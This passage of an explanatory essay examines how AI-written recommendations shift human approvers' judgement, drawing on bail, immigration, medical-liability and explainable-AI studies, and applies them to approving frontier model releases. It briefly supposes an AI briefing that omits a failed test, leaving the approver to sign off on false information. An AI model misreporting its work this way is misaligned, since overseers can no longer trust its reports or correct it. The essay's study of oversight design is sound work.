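Benk and Miller's data only weakly support their further claim that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. The participants were lay people from an online panel, and "expertise" meant how much they knew about the task. This knowledge predicted d′ but not the criterion, c. Equal susceptibility would mean that a recommendation moves the criterion by the same amount for experts and novices, and finding that knowledge and the criterion are unrelated doesn't show that.

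*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online panel in judging whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a label, which was right 80% of the time. When the label was wrong, the tutors followed it in 66% of cases and the lay people in 76%. Without any label, the two groups had got such items wrong 52% and 54% of the time, so wrong labels misled both groups, but the tutors less.

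The tutors gained little from their resistance, because they also rejected more of the correct labels. With labels, they were 70% accurate and the lay people 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The tutors were not obviously experts at this task, since their average age was 22 and without AI they did no better than the lay group. The airline pilots who replanned flights had much stronger credentials, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' experience and their performance, but thirty pilots are too few to rule one out. Overall, a company has little reason to assume that senior approvers are immune to bad advice, though there is not enough evidence to say how vulnerable they are.

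### Two tests of evaluative AI

The evidence-only condition in the word puzzles follows a proposal called evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller made in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system gives people evidence for and against the hypotheses they are considering, without necessarily recommending one. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve some decisions, such as those made in very large numbers. Two experiments in 2024 tested the proposal and got different results.

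Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

The evidence was a score for each feature of the house, such as its age or location. The score compares how probable the feature is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

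weight of evidence = log [P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | other hypotheses)]

A positive score supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For instance, if a good location is twice as common among expensive houses as among other houses, a good location counts in favour of a high price.

People who saw the evidence for all three prices did best, with a Brier score of 0.267 against 0.290 for people with a recommendation. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. When the model was wrong, people who saw the evidence agreed with it 53% of the time, compared with 74% for people with a recommendation. But they also disagreed with it more often when it was right, in 24% of cases against 18%.

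The group that saw only the evidence for a hidden prediction did no better than the group with recommendations. Its members disagreed with 41% of the model's correct predictions, probably because they had to guess which price the evidence supported. A company could create the same problem if it had an AI write a briefing to support a verdict and then deleted the verdict.

Even in the most successful version, people who saw all the scores could often work out the model's prediction, because it was the price with the best total score. They could then repeat the model's mistakes. In a smaller follow-up, where participants explained their choices, the evidence for one expensive house pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw the full evidence chose medium.

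Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Better estimates earned a larger bonus. The model's recommendation was also a probability. In the group meant to represent evaluative AI, people could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income.

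| What participants received | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the order of the groups means little. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.250, only slightly worse than the group with buttons.

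Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. In the German experiment, only 63% of the people given buttons to open the evidence did so in every round, whereas Le and colleagues showed it by default. The evidence-only group is therefore a fairer comparison, and its average score was close to that of the recommendation-only group. Each person also made only four estimates, so individual scores varied widely, and this variation could have hidden a small benefit.

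The quality of the advice probably mattered more. Le and colleagues chose houses so that their model was wrong on half of them, whereas the German model was wrong about a quarter of the strangers. In the house experiment, a recommendation made people about 7 percentage points more likely to agree with a correct model and 21 points more likely to agree with a wrong one. If everyone who disagreed with a wrong model chose the correct answer, the gain and loss in accuracy would cancel out when the model was wrong 24% of the time. The true figure is higher because there were three prices to choose from, and some people who disagreed with a wrong model chose another wrong price. Evidence should therefore do better than a recommendation when the model is wrong half the time, and have little or no advantage when it is wrong a quarter of the time. Both results fit this pattern.

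Miller is also an author of the house experiment and the word-puzzle study, while Kornowicz tested the idea independently. These studies show that an experiment with unusually bad advice can make withholding recommendations look better than it would be with a more reliable AI. They don't settle whether evaluative AI would help an approver.

### Where the time savings come from

In the word-puzzle experiment, people who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle, while people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds. The faster group also had much less to read, which may explain some of the difference.

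The German results separate these two causes. Given the same amount of evidence, people took 57 seconds with a recommendation and 56 without one, so the recommendation saved no time. Gegoff and colleagues found a saving of only about two seconds, from 18.9 to 17.0, among students who had charts in both halves of their experiment. For the tutors in the praise experiment, adding a written explanation to GPT-4's label raised the average time from 5.9 seconds to 10.3.

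Most of the time saved by a recommendation may therefore come from people reading less of the evidence. If an approver reads a ten-page briefing equally carefully with or without a recommendation, a "proceed" at the end may save only a few minutes of thought. Large savings are a reason to check whether the approver has read the rest of the briefing. The comparison is rough, since approvals can involve hours of discussion that a recommendation might shorten, and none of these tasks involved similar discussion.

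### How often the AI can be wrong

A recommendation raises accuracy only if it is right often enough, and how often that is depends on what people do with it. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong and f the share of right recommendations that approvers follow. Let d be the share of wrong ones they catch, and a their accuracy without a recommendation. With a recommendation, they decide correctly in (1 − w) × f + w × d of cases. This is higher than a when:

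w < (f − a) / (f − d)

Suppose approvers follow 98% of right recommendations, catch 30% of wrong ones, and would be 90% accurate without recommendations. Recommendations then improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong in less than about 12% of cases (0.08 / 0.68). Accuracy rises to 94.6% if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and falls to 84.4% if it is wrong in 20%.

The more accurate approvers are on their own, the more accurate the AI must be for its recommendations to help. If approvers were 95% accurate alone, the break-even error rate for the AI would fall to about 4%, and if they were 80% accurate, it would rise to 26%. Better checking also raises the break-even rate a lot. If approvers caught 60% of wrong recommendations, with the other figures unchanged, they could benefit from an AI that was wrong up to 21% of the time.

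The experiments give some idea of realistic values for d. The students who chose vehicles would have been right on 82.5% of missions if they had followed every recommendation. They were right on 89%, so they must have caught more than a third of the wrong recommendations, even if they never rejected a right one. In the praise experiment, when given only a label, the tutors caught 34% of wrong labels and the lay people about 25%.

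The figures from Chen and colleagues allow a rough test of the formula. The tutors' overall accuracy implies that they followed about 79% of right labels, and the lay people about 87%, which puts their break-even error rates at about 22% and 25%. GPT-4 was wrong 20% of the time, just below both rates, so the formula predicts little benefit. The labels raised the tutors' accuracy by less than one percentage point and the lay group's by about three.

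One reason for the small gains is that people and GPT-4 tended to get the same items wrong. Without labels, the tutors were right on about 75% of the items that GPT-4 got right, but on only 48% of those it got wrong. If the same is true of safety evidence, wrong recommendations will tend to come in the cases where approvers are least able to notice them.

The formula treats f, d and a as fixed, but they may change. Approvers may start to reject an AI's good advice after seeing it make several mistakes, or stop checking if they never see a mistake. A company that measures these rates now can't assume they will hold for the next model.

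### What overrides add

In the example with a 5% error rate, accepting every recommendation would give 95% accuracy, slightly more than the 94.6% that approvers reach when they sometimes override. Most of their overrides are mistakes because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. With the same values of f and d, overrides improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about 6% of cases.

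Real overrides can be much worse than those in the example. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided on bail with advice from an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. The researchers found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

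An approver who reads only an AI's briefing has little information that the AI lacks. They are also likely to see something striking, such as a transcript in which the model threatens a user. The bail evidence suggests that this approver is poorly placed to judge when to override the AI's recommendation. They would be better placed after speaking to the people who ran the tests or reading a sample of the logs.

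The bail result only partly applies here. Judges decide many broadly similar cases, and researchers can use the outcomes to estimate how accurate an algorithm is. A company approves only a few frontier models a year, each different from the last, so nobody may know whether its AI is wrong 2% of the time or 20%. In the example, overriding the AI does more good than harm on average only if its error rate is above 6%.

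### When one mistake is worse than the other

These calculations all assume that releasing a flawed model is as bad as halting a sound one. That is usually untrue for a frontier model, so the break-even point also depends on whether the wrong recommendations favor release or halting.

Take 1,000 decisions in which 100 of the models are flawed. The AI is wrong 50 times, or in 5% of cases, well below the 12% limit. As before, the approver follows 98% of right recommendations and catches 30% of wrong ones, and is 90% accurate without any. The expected results are:

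| Situation | Flawed models released | Sound models halted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All 50 wrong recommendations are "proceed" | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| All 50 wrong recommendations are "halt" | 2 | 52 | 54 |

Recommendations cut the number of mistakes almost in half in both cases. But when the AI errs only by recommending "proceed", the approver releases more than three times as many flawed models as they would unaided. Such recommendations do more harm than good if releasing a flawed model is more than about 2.8 times as bad as halting a sound one. The approver with a 10% risk threshold in the earlier example considers it nine times as bad, so they would be better off without these recommendations. The same approver would benefit from an AI that is wrong just as often but errs only by recommending "halt".

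## How a recommendation changes the risk an approver will accept

These calculations use a fixed risk threshold for the approver, but a recommendation may change that threshold. An approver who would normally halt a release at a 7% chance of serious harm might allow it after reading "proceed", even if the recommendation gave them no new information about the danger. The best evidence for such an effect comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges had received risk assessments for years before the state added recommendations to them.

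### Kentucky's bail judges

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. A court officer phones the judge within a day, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and gets an answer in a few minutes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

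Throughout that period, officers scored each defendant with 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person already had a case pending. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could hear the level but not the score. On June 8, 2011, a state law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

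Adding the recommendation "so no money bail" to the rating "moderate risk" gave judges no new information about the defendant's chance of a new arrest or a missed court date. If recommendations worked only by informing people, judges should have made the same decisions as before.

They became more lenient instead, and Albright measured the change in two ways. The first compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, before and after the law. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the group with recommendations, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%.

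The other method compared defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14. They posed similar risks, but only those who scored 13 received the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release these defendants without money bail. Part of that gap had other causes, because the defendants who scored 13 also had the milder label "moderate" and fewer of them had felony convictions. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

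### What else the law changed

The same law made it mandatory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have started hearing the level and the recommendation at the same time, so the level could account for part of the 6.2 points.

To estimate how large that part was, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk. The label changes there but the recommendation doesn't, since defendants on both sides had no recommendation before the law and the same one after it. The difference in leniency across this line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who were new to the labels reacted to them like other judges, the ratio of these numbers implies that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the label was new. In percentage points:

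effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

L, the effect of hearing "moderate" rather than "high", is at most about 8.1 points, because 80% of it can't exceed the 6.5-point gap from before the law. The recommendation alone therefore added 4.6 to 6.2 points, making lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common among defendants near the line.

The lower end of this range is uncertain because it depends on the 80% figure, which comes from less than three months of data before the law and a 2-point difference that isn't statistically significant. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the same calculation would give a range that includes the recommendation having no effect.

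Albright also ran a check that doesn't depend on the 80%. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero, so any judge could tell they were low risk. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail. The recommendation raised this by about 15 percentage points, an increase that new information can hardly explain.

(Other accounts of the study give higher figures. The March 2024 version, Albright (2024), put the increase for marginal cases at 50%, and so does McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.)

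### How far the Kentucky result carries over

A company shouldn't expect the same 30 to 40% in its own approvals, because Kentucky's judges had a few minutes per case and their recommendation came from the state legislature. Some judges may have followed it because it showed what lawmakers wanted. An AI's "proceed" has no such authority unless the company gives it some, for example by requiring anyone who overrides it to explain why in writing.

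Elsewhere, recommendations have made little difference. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports preliminary results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge risk scores and a recommendation in even-numbered cases, and neither in odd-numbered cases. Among 1,891 cases, the judge released 74.4% of defendants on a signed promise to return when the scores and recommendation were available, and 74.8% when they weren't. These averages may hide opposite effects, since the researchers found tentative signs that the judge was more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the scores marked as risky. The trial can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores.

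A recommendation has more room to change decisions when it differs from what people already do. Kentucky's recommendation to release defendants without money bail applied to about 90% of cases, while judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants that way.

Even there, the effect on who stayed in jail may have been much smaller. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed recommendations. Presumably, many defendants who no longer had to pay bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

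### Removing one of the recommendations

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a risk tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used, which could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it never recommended release. Actual releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

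The effect is large, but its cause is less clear than in Kentucky. Albright notes that the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so officers may have been reacting to different risk assessments. Officers could also have understood the change as an instruction to release fewer people. Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation, which gave officers a reason to stop ordering such releases.

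The ICE case is still a useful warning for anyone writing rules for AI briefings. If a company allows its AI to recommend "halt" but never "proceed", every release will lack the AI's support, and the approver might become more reluctant to release than their own judgement of the risk would justify. The company may want that extra caution, but it shouldn't assume that the rule leaves the decision entirely to the approver.

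### How blame moves the threshold

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how a recommendation can change a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. They assume that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it also went against the recommendation. Albright gives the real example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

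Let C1 be the cost of a needless halt, which is the lost benefit of a safe release, and C2 the cost of a harmful approval. The earlier formula for the risk threshold, B / (B + H), then becomes:

C1 / (C1 + C2)

If approving a harmful model is 19 times as bad as halting a safe one, the threshold for halting is a 5% chance of serious harm, so an approver who estimates a 7% chance halts the model.

Now suppose that the AI recommends "proceed". An approver who halts anyway expects some extra blame, D1, if the halt turns out to be needless. The cost of a needless halt becomes C1 + D1, and the threshold becomes:

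(C1 + D1) / (C1 + C2 + D1)

If D1 is 1, the threshold is 2/21, or 9.5%. The approver still believes there is a 7% chance of serious harm but now releases the model.

If the AI recommends "halt", the extra blame, D2, comes with a harmful approval instead:

C1 / (C1 + C2 + D2)

If D2 is 19, the threshold falls to 1/39, or 2.6%. The approver would then halt a model with a 3% chance of serious harm, although they would have released it without a recommendation.

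Both of these values follow from assuming that approvers are loss averse, meaning that they give losses more weight than gains of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion has the same effect as blame if people judge results against what the recommended action would have produced. D1 is then (λ − 1) × C1 and D2 is (λ − 1) × C2, where λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. If losses count twice as much as gains, D1 is 1 and D2 is 19. An approver's threshold could therefore move even if nobody at the company would criticise them for an override.

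A "proceed" recommendation can also lead to a release for a good reason. If the AI has read logs that the approver hasn't, its recommendation is some evidence that the model is safer than the approver thought. An approver who lowers their estimate of the risk from 7% to 4% will release the model without changing their 5% threshold. The decision looks the same whether the estimate or the threshold changed, so a company that wants to know which it was has to ask for the approver's estimate before and after they see the recommendation.

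### Which overrides attract blame

The extra blame probably isn't equal in both directions. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Likewise, nobody sees whether a halted AI model would have been safe. This suggests that D1 is often small, and that a "halt" recommendation moves the threshold more than a "proceed" recommendation does.

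A company that sells AI models may be different, since the downsides of delay are easy to see. Customers complain, a launch date passes, and a competitor may release a similar model without obvious harm. An approver who stopped a release against the AI's advice could then come under pressure to defend the decision, even if nobody proves that the halted model was safe.

Some overrides burden the approver however they turn out, such as when the approver must fill in a long form to contradict the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess represent this burden as a fixed cost, d, which makes the threshold (C1 + d) / (C1 + C2) after "proceed" and (C1 − d) / (C1 + C2) after "halt". With the same values for C1 and C2, and d equal to 1, the thresholds are 10% and 0%. If approvers find contradicting the AI as unpleasant as a needless halt, they will approve a model against a "halt" recommendation only if they are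 certain that it is safe. For them to follow "proceed" when they were certain of harm, d would have to be nineteen times as large.

### Cover for the approver

Albright explains the Kentucky result slightly differently. In her model, a judge who follows the recommendation suffers less for a harmful mistake, because the judge can pass some of the blame to the legislature. An approver who follows an AI's "proceed" may similarly feel less exposed to blame if the release goes wrong, whatever their legal liability. If this cuts the perceived C2 from 19 to 9, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%.

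| Situation | Threshold | Decision at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1/(1 + 19) = 5% | Halt |
| "Proceed", with extra blame for a needless halt | (1 + 1)/(1 + 19 + 1) = 9.5% | Release |
| "Proceed", with cover for a harmful approval | 1/(1 + 9) = 10% | Release |
| "Halt", with extra blame for a harmful approval | 1/(1 + 19 + 19) = 2.6% | Halt |

The approver releases the model in both "proceed" cases, but a company would need a different remedy for each. If approvers fear blame for needless halts, the company should protect people who halt in good faith. If they feel that the AI's recommendation protects them from blame, the company should make clear that they are responsible for a harmful release even when they followed the recommendation.

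The Kentucky data fit Albright's explanation a little better than the idea that judges feared blame for going against the recommendation. They had little reason to fear it, because a judge who demanded money bail from a harmless defendant was unlikely to be found out. But the data can't rule out other causes. Judges may have followed the law out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason. Albright says only that the results are consistent with a change in the consequences judges face for mistakes.

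### When a recommendation is worse than none

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation that decision-makers interpret correctly can't make their decisions worse on average if they face no extra blame for ignoring it. They use whatever information it contains and are otherwise free to disagree. With enough extra blame, a recommendation can be worse than none.

In an extreme example, an approver has to decide on 200 models. After talking to the testers, the approver correctly believes that 100 of the models each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm and the other 100 each have a 20% chance. With a threshold of 5%, they release the safer group and halt the riskier one. They can expect one harmful approval, with a loss of 19, and 80 needless halts, with a loss of 1 each, for a total of 99.

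Now an AI recommends "proceed" for every model, so its recommendation gives the approver no information. If D1 is 4, the approver's threshold rises to 5/24, or just under 21%, and they release all 200 models even though they still know which are riskier. They can expect 21 harmful approvals and a total loss of 399, about four times as much as before.

This result depends mostly on two assumptions, that the blame is large and that the AI has much less information than the approver. The second will often be false when the approver reads only the AI's briefing. It is more realistic when the approver has followed the testing for weeks, or knows that a major customer plans to use the model in a way that nobody tested.

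Another result from the model applies to many more briefings. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that if the approver already has the AI's probability estimate, an explicit recommendation can only distort the decision. If a briefing gives the risk as 7% and then recommends proceeding, the recommendation adds no information, but it may still change how much risk the approver will accept.

That conclusion depends on approvers reliably comparing the estimate with their own threshold. Busy people may not, and a recommendation could then prevent some careless mistakes. The conclusion also depends on the company and the approver agreeing on how bad a needless halt and a harmful approval would be.

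Leaving out the recommendation may not remove the blame either. A doctor can treat a high risk score as an implicit recommendation to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess extend their model to such cases, and for this reason they also consider withholding the estimate itself in borderline cases. Similarly, an approver who releases a model despite a written estimate of 12% may fear the same criticism as one who ignored a recommendation to halt.

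### When the shift corrects a mistake

So far, we have treated any change in the approver's threshold as a distortion, which makes sense only if the original threshold was right. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that pressure to follow recommendations may improve decisions if the decision-maker initially misjudges how bad each kind of error would be.

Kentucky's legislature was trying to make such a correction. The number of people incarcerated had grown considerably between 2000 and 2010, and lawmakers wanted judges to demand money bail less often. McKay suggests that judges may be too strict when left to themselves, because only their lenient mistakes are visible. A recommendation that shields judges from some of the blame for lenient decisions helps offset this imbalance.

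Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges also supports this view. In it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so more pressure to follow it would probably have improved their decisions. The judges' problem was poor prediction rather than misjudging how bad each kind of error is, but the remedy is the same.

Approvers of AI models may need correcting in the opposite direction. Suppose a harmful approval is 19 times as bad as a needless halt for the public, but only 9 times as bad for an executive whose company earns money from the release and bears only part of the harm. The executive's threshold is then 10%, while the public's is 5%. If the AI recommends "halt" and D2 is 10, the executive's threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%, which matches the public's. But if the AI recommends "proceed" and D1 is 1, the executive's threshold rises from 10% to 2/11,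 or about 18%.

So if an approver is too bold, recommending "halt" helps correct that and recommending "proceed" makes it worse. The reverse is true of an approver who is too cautious. A company can't count on recommendations to improve its approvers' thresholds unless it knows whether those approvers are too bold or too cautious. If it doesn't know, it would do better to agree on a threshold in advance.

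### Whose threshold is it?

A recommendation depends on a choice about how much risk is acceptable, and that choice can be public or hidden. Kentucky's was public because elected lawmakers made it in a law anyone could read. The law recommended leniency for every score below 14. According to Albright, a limit of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and a limit of 2 would have meant recommending that they be stricter. All three limits are compatible with the same predictions about defendants.

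ICE's choice was much harder to see. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) say they were the first to obtain and publish the agency's method. The tool's recommendations were supposed to reflect the risk that a person would flee or endanger the public, but Evans and Koulish found that political preferences about enforcement drove the recommendations. An officer who saw "detain" could not easily tell whether the person was dangerous or the agency just wanted to detain more people.

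Even when a tool's predictions are accurate, its recommendations depend on a judgment about how much risk to accept. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime was considered harmful enough.

If a briefing gives both a risk estimate and a recommendation, an approver can partly work out how the AI weighed a harmful approval against a needless halt. An AI that estimates a 7% risk and recommends "proceed" has treated a harmful approval as at most about 13 times as bad as a needless halt (0.93/0.07). If the briefing leaves out the 7%, an approver who disagrees with "proceed" can't tell whether they disagree with the AI about the evidence or about acceptable risk.

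Before relying on its AI's recommendations, a company can look for the level of risk at which they switch from "proceed" to "halt". It can give the AI the same briefing many times, changing only the estimated probability of serious harm, from 1% up to 20%. If the answer changes at 12% and the company's own limit is 5%, the AI will recommend releases that the company has already decided are too dangerous. If merely rewording the briefing moves that point, the AI has no stable threshold, and its recommendation on a close case is of little use to the approver.

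## Who is responsible when the approver follows or overrules the AI

Suppose the company in the invented case releases its model because the AI recommended it, and one of the two unexplained failures recurs and harms customers. Investigators will want to know who decided that 46 passes outweighed two failures. A written recommendation helps them because it records a verdict and the approver's signature shows that a person accepted it, but the approver can also use the recommendation as an excuse.

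### A paper trail that can double as a shield

The argument for recording the AI's recommendations is that they make mistakes traceable. If the AI recommended release and the approver halted it, the approver has to explain the disagreement on file. If the AI was wrong, engineers can look for the step where its reasoning failed and search other briefings for the same error. This is much harder if the briefing presented only evidence but its wording influenced the approver.

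The argument against recommending a decision is that the approver can pass blame to the AI, which has no job, salary or licence to lose. Some professionals openly value this protection. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict reoffending. Many did not think the tools were particularly reliable, but still preferred to use them because this reduced their personal and professional risk.

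Records can also be one-sided if only overrides need a written explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues say that such rules make disagreement "procedurally costly" and make the system's output the standard against which people must defend their own judgement. They give the example of NarxCare, a system that American doctors consult when prescribing. Its records mostly serve to hold doctors to account for disagreeing with it, and those who depart from its recommendations risk a reputation as "overprescribers" and, in the worst case, losing their licence.

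### Blame without control

The approver can also get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for a failure in an automated system that they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

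One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

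An approver who reads only a briefing depends on it much as those operators depended on their instruments. If the AI leaves out a failed test, the approver may make a reasonable decision based on false information and still be the only person whose name is on the release.

The comparison works less well for a chief executive. The operators couldn't redesign their control room during an emergency, but a chief executive can postpone the meeting, ask for the logs or talk to the testers. The chief executive may also have chosen the AI and set the deadline. "Crumple zone" better describes a middle manager who receives one page on Friday afternoon and has until 17:00 to object.

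Such a manager can also be blamed for either decision. JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes this problem among social workers who use predictive algorithms. People accuse them of ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

### Does pressure make people check?

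Holding approvers responsible would be easier to justify if it made them more careful, which seems to depend on what they have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a fallible automated aid. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, people who were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than people who were accountable only for a tracking task or for nothing.

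This suggests that a company should be careful about what it praises and criticises. Approvers have little reason to open the logs if they mainly have to answer for late decisions, and more reason if they may have to defend their risk estimates in front of the people who ran the tests.

The effect was weaker among professionals. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability did not significantly change performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

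Public pressure has an even less encouraging record. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) covers 38,953 hearings before 55 bail judges who had an algorithm's advice, 17 of whom were up for reelection. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released about two thirds of those defendants anyway, according to the paper's online appendix.

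Just before an election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little. This is slightly surprising, since the same researchers had found that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and one might have expected following it more often to help.

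This is probably because voters notice lenient mistakes more than strict ones. Approvers may similarly follow every "halt" recommendation after a well-publicised AI accident, then relax once attention fades.

### What jurors punish

Approvers who expect an AI's agreement to protect them may be disappointed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* gives the share who sided with the patient:

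| What jurors heard about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% |
| The AI found the bleeding | 72.9% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and those conditions also did not differ significantly in the other case, a missed lung cancer. So an AI that made the same mistake did little or nothing to protect the radiologist, but one that disagreed made the radiologist look considerably worse. For an approver, the equivalent of that disagreement is releasing a harmful model after the AI recommended "halt".

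Mock jurors' judgments also depended on how the radiologist worked with the AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment with 282 of them. In the scenario, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked once before seeing the result and again afterwards.

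The radiologist was equally wrong both times. Jurors may have given credit for an independent judgement or just for looking twice, and the experiment can't show which. A process that is easier to defend in court isn't necessarily more accurate. A company could adopt the same procedure for approvals, lower its legal risk and still release as many flawed models as before.

Advice about treatment produced a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were blamed less than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not blamed less than those who accepted it.

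These studies all asked lay people about medicine, where they can compare the doctor's choice with standard care. Frontier AI has no standard as settled. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) also point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some legal systems court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability. The people running an internal inquiry at an AI company would be more like those experts, and might give more weight to what the approver had read.

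### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses over-reliance on AI advice, though not in this setting. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. It singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, so it applies to evidence-only aids as much as to those that recommend a decision.

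Article 14 almost certainly does not cover a developer's internal decision to release a model. It applies only to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Writing safety briefings for a company's own executives is not a listed use. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Separate provisions require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but these duties fall on the company and don't specify whether an AI may recommend a release or which employee is responsible for one.

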